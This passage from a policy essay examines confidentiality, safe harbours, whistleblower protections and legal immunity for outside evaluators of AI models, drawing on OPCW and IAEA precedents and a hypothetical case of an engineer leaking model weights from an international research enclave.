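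Under its terms with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, the evaluator Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than a plain confidentiality clause, but the public may never learn of an employee's warning if Apollo can't verify it.

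Who pays the evaluators also matters. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report whether an auditor who published an unfavourable finding would lose its business. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its embedded evaluators, but says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources.

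### Safe harbours and protection for whistleblowers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who stay within stated limits. Software companies offer safe harbours to encourage outsiders to report security flaws. In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI developers do the same for people who test their models. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing the models, provided the researchers acted in good faith and followed rules on disclosure.

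A safe harbour for on-site work would protect an evaluator from penalties if she opens a file she didn't know was out of scope, reports it the same day and keeps no copy. Without that protection she has a reason to stay silent, and the developer doesn't learn that its permissions are wrong. The protection shouldn't extend to copying weights. Nobody needs them to warn the public about a model, so a scheme can forbid removing them under any circumstances and still protect people who report what they found.

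American trade-secret law has a whistleblower exception for people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It protects them from prosecution and civil suits, and it isn't limited to employees, so an evaluator could use it. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist or METR, or someone who reports that an AI company is taking a serious risk but doesn't suspect a violation of law.

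California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect visiting evaluators. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and their staff as well as employees, and in some cases people who go to the press.

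The Digital Economy Act protects some disclosures of research data, but its rules are stricter for tax data. For most research data, the ban on disclosure doesn't apply to protected whistleblowing or to journalism in the public interest. Data from the tax authority has no such exception, and the accused has to prove a reasonable belief that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already public. A secrecy law for AI could apply the stricter rule to model weights and the more generous one to safety findings.

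### Officials with immunity

An international body faces a further problem, because its host country can't simply prosecute its staff. UN officials have immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, even after they leave. This prevents a government from jailing an official over a report it dislikes. The immunity belongs to the UN rather than the official, and the Secretary-General has a duty to waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the UN's interests. The IAEA has a similar rule.

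Stealing a model is hardly an official act, but the organisation still gets to state its view first on whether the thief has any immunity to waive. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that national courts should give great weight to the Secretary-General's finding that an act was official, and set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. The organisation's premises and archives are normally protected too, so police can't search an enclave there or seize its logs without the organisation's consent.

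The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has the more detailed breach procedure of the two inspection bodies. Its Director-General must start an investigation if there are sufficient signs of a breach, or if any member state alleges one. He must discipline staff who broke their confidentiality obligations, and in serious cases may waive their immunity. Member states must help "to the extent possible". The organisation itself isn't liable for what its staff leak. Disputes involving both a member state and the organisation go to a Confidentiality Commission, whose members come from all the regional groups. The Commission appears never to have settled a dispute.

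The IAEA's rules leave more to the agency. The Additional Protocol requires it to have procedures for handling breaches of confidentiality, and its Board of Governors approves and reviews those procedures. The agency can dismiss an offender and waive their immunity, but it has no equivalent of the Confidentiality Commission. A state that suspects a leak can also refuse the inspector. Iran barred two inspectors in 2010 after accusing them of giving out false information about its nuclear work.

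The OPCW used its procedure after internal documents about a suspected chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma became public in 2019. Investigators concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors, who both disputed the organisation's published findings about the attack, had breached confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistleblowers, while their supporters, including the OPCW's first Director-General, thought the organisation was suppressing dissent. Arias decided on the breach while heading the organisation whose report the two had criticised. An AI research body should have someone other than its head make that decision.

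### A leak by a scientist who has gone home

Suppose an AI research body has adopted the OPCW's rules. An engineer named Renner spends two years there on secondment from a state laboratory in a country that does not extradite its citizens. He goes home in March. In June a company in his country launches a model that gives the same unusual answers as one in the enclave, and the government that supplied the enclave's model complains.

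The Director-General has to open an investigation. The logs show that Renner made an editable copy in January, and the record of its destruction has only one of the two required signatures. This is suspicious, but the second custodian may have forgotten to sign. Investigators would need to compare the company's weights with their own, but the company refuses to hand its weights over.

They ask Renner for an interview. He no longer works for the body, so it can't dismiss him or order him to attend. It can ban him from returning. His secrecy agreement still binds him, but only a court can enforce that agreement. His government promises to help and reports in September that it has found nothing.

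The Director-General then waives any immunity Renner had and gives the logs to the host country's police. A judge issues an arrest warrant, but Renner's country refuses to hand him over. Some countries that don't extradite their citizens will try them at home instead. This one may have received the weights, and its prosecutors do nothing.

The Confidentiality Commission can hear the dispute between the governments and the body, establish facts and suggest a settlement, but it can't make Renner appear or erase the model. The government that lost the weights can't recover its loss from the body because the body isn't liable.

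The warrant still makes it unsafe for Renner to travel. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal American aviation secrets, and extradited him to the United States, where a court later sentenced him to 20 years. Someone who stays at home avoids this risk. A Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain nuclear secrets. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985, when his centrifuges were already running in Pakistan, because he had not been properly served with the summons.

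The body's members could use the founding treaty to close some of these gaps. They could declare that removing weights is never an official act, so that no waiver is needed, and let the host's police see the relevant logs once an independent judge finds good evidence. The judge's role would be to stop the host from using a claim of theft against a researcher whose findings it disliked. Each state could agree to try its own citizens if it won't extradite them, and to lose its places in the enclave if it refuses to cooperate.

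The last of these is probably the strongest penalty because it affects a government that wants access. But it would also remove innocent colleagues from the same country, and a government that already has the model weights may no longer care about losing its places.
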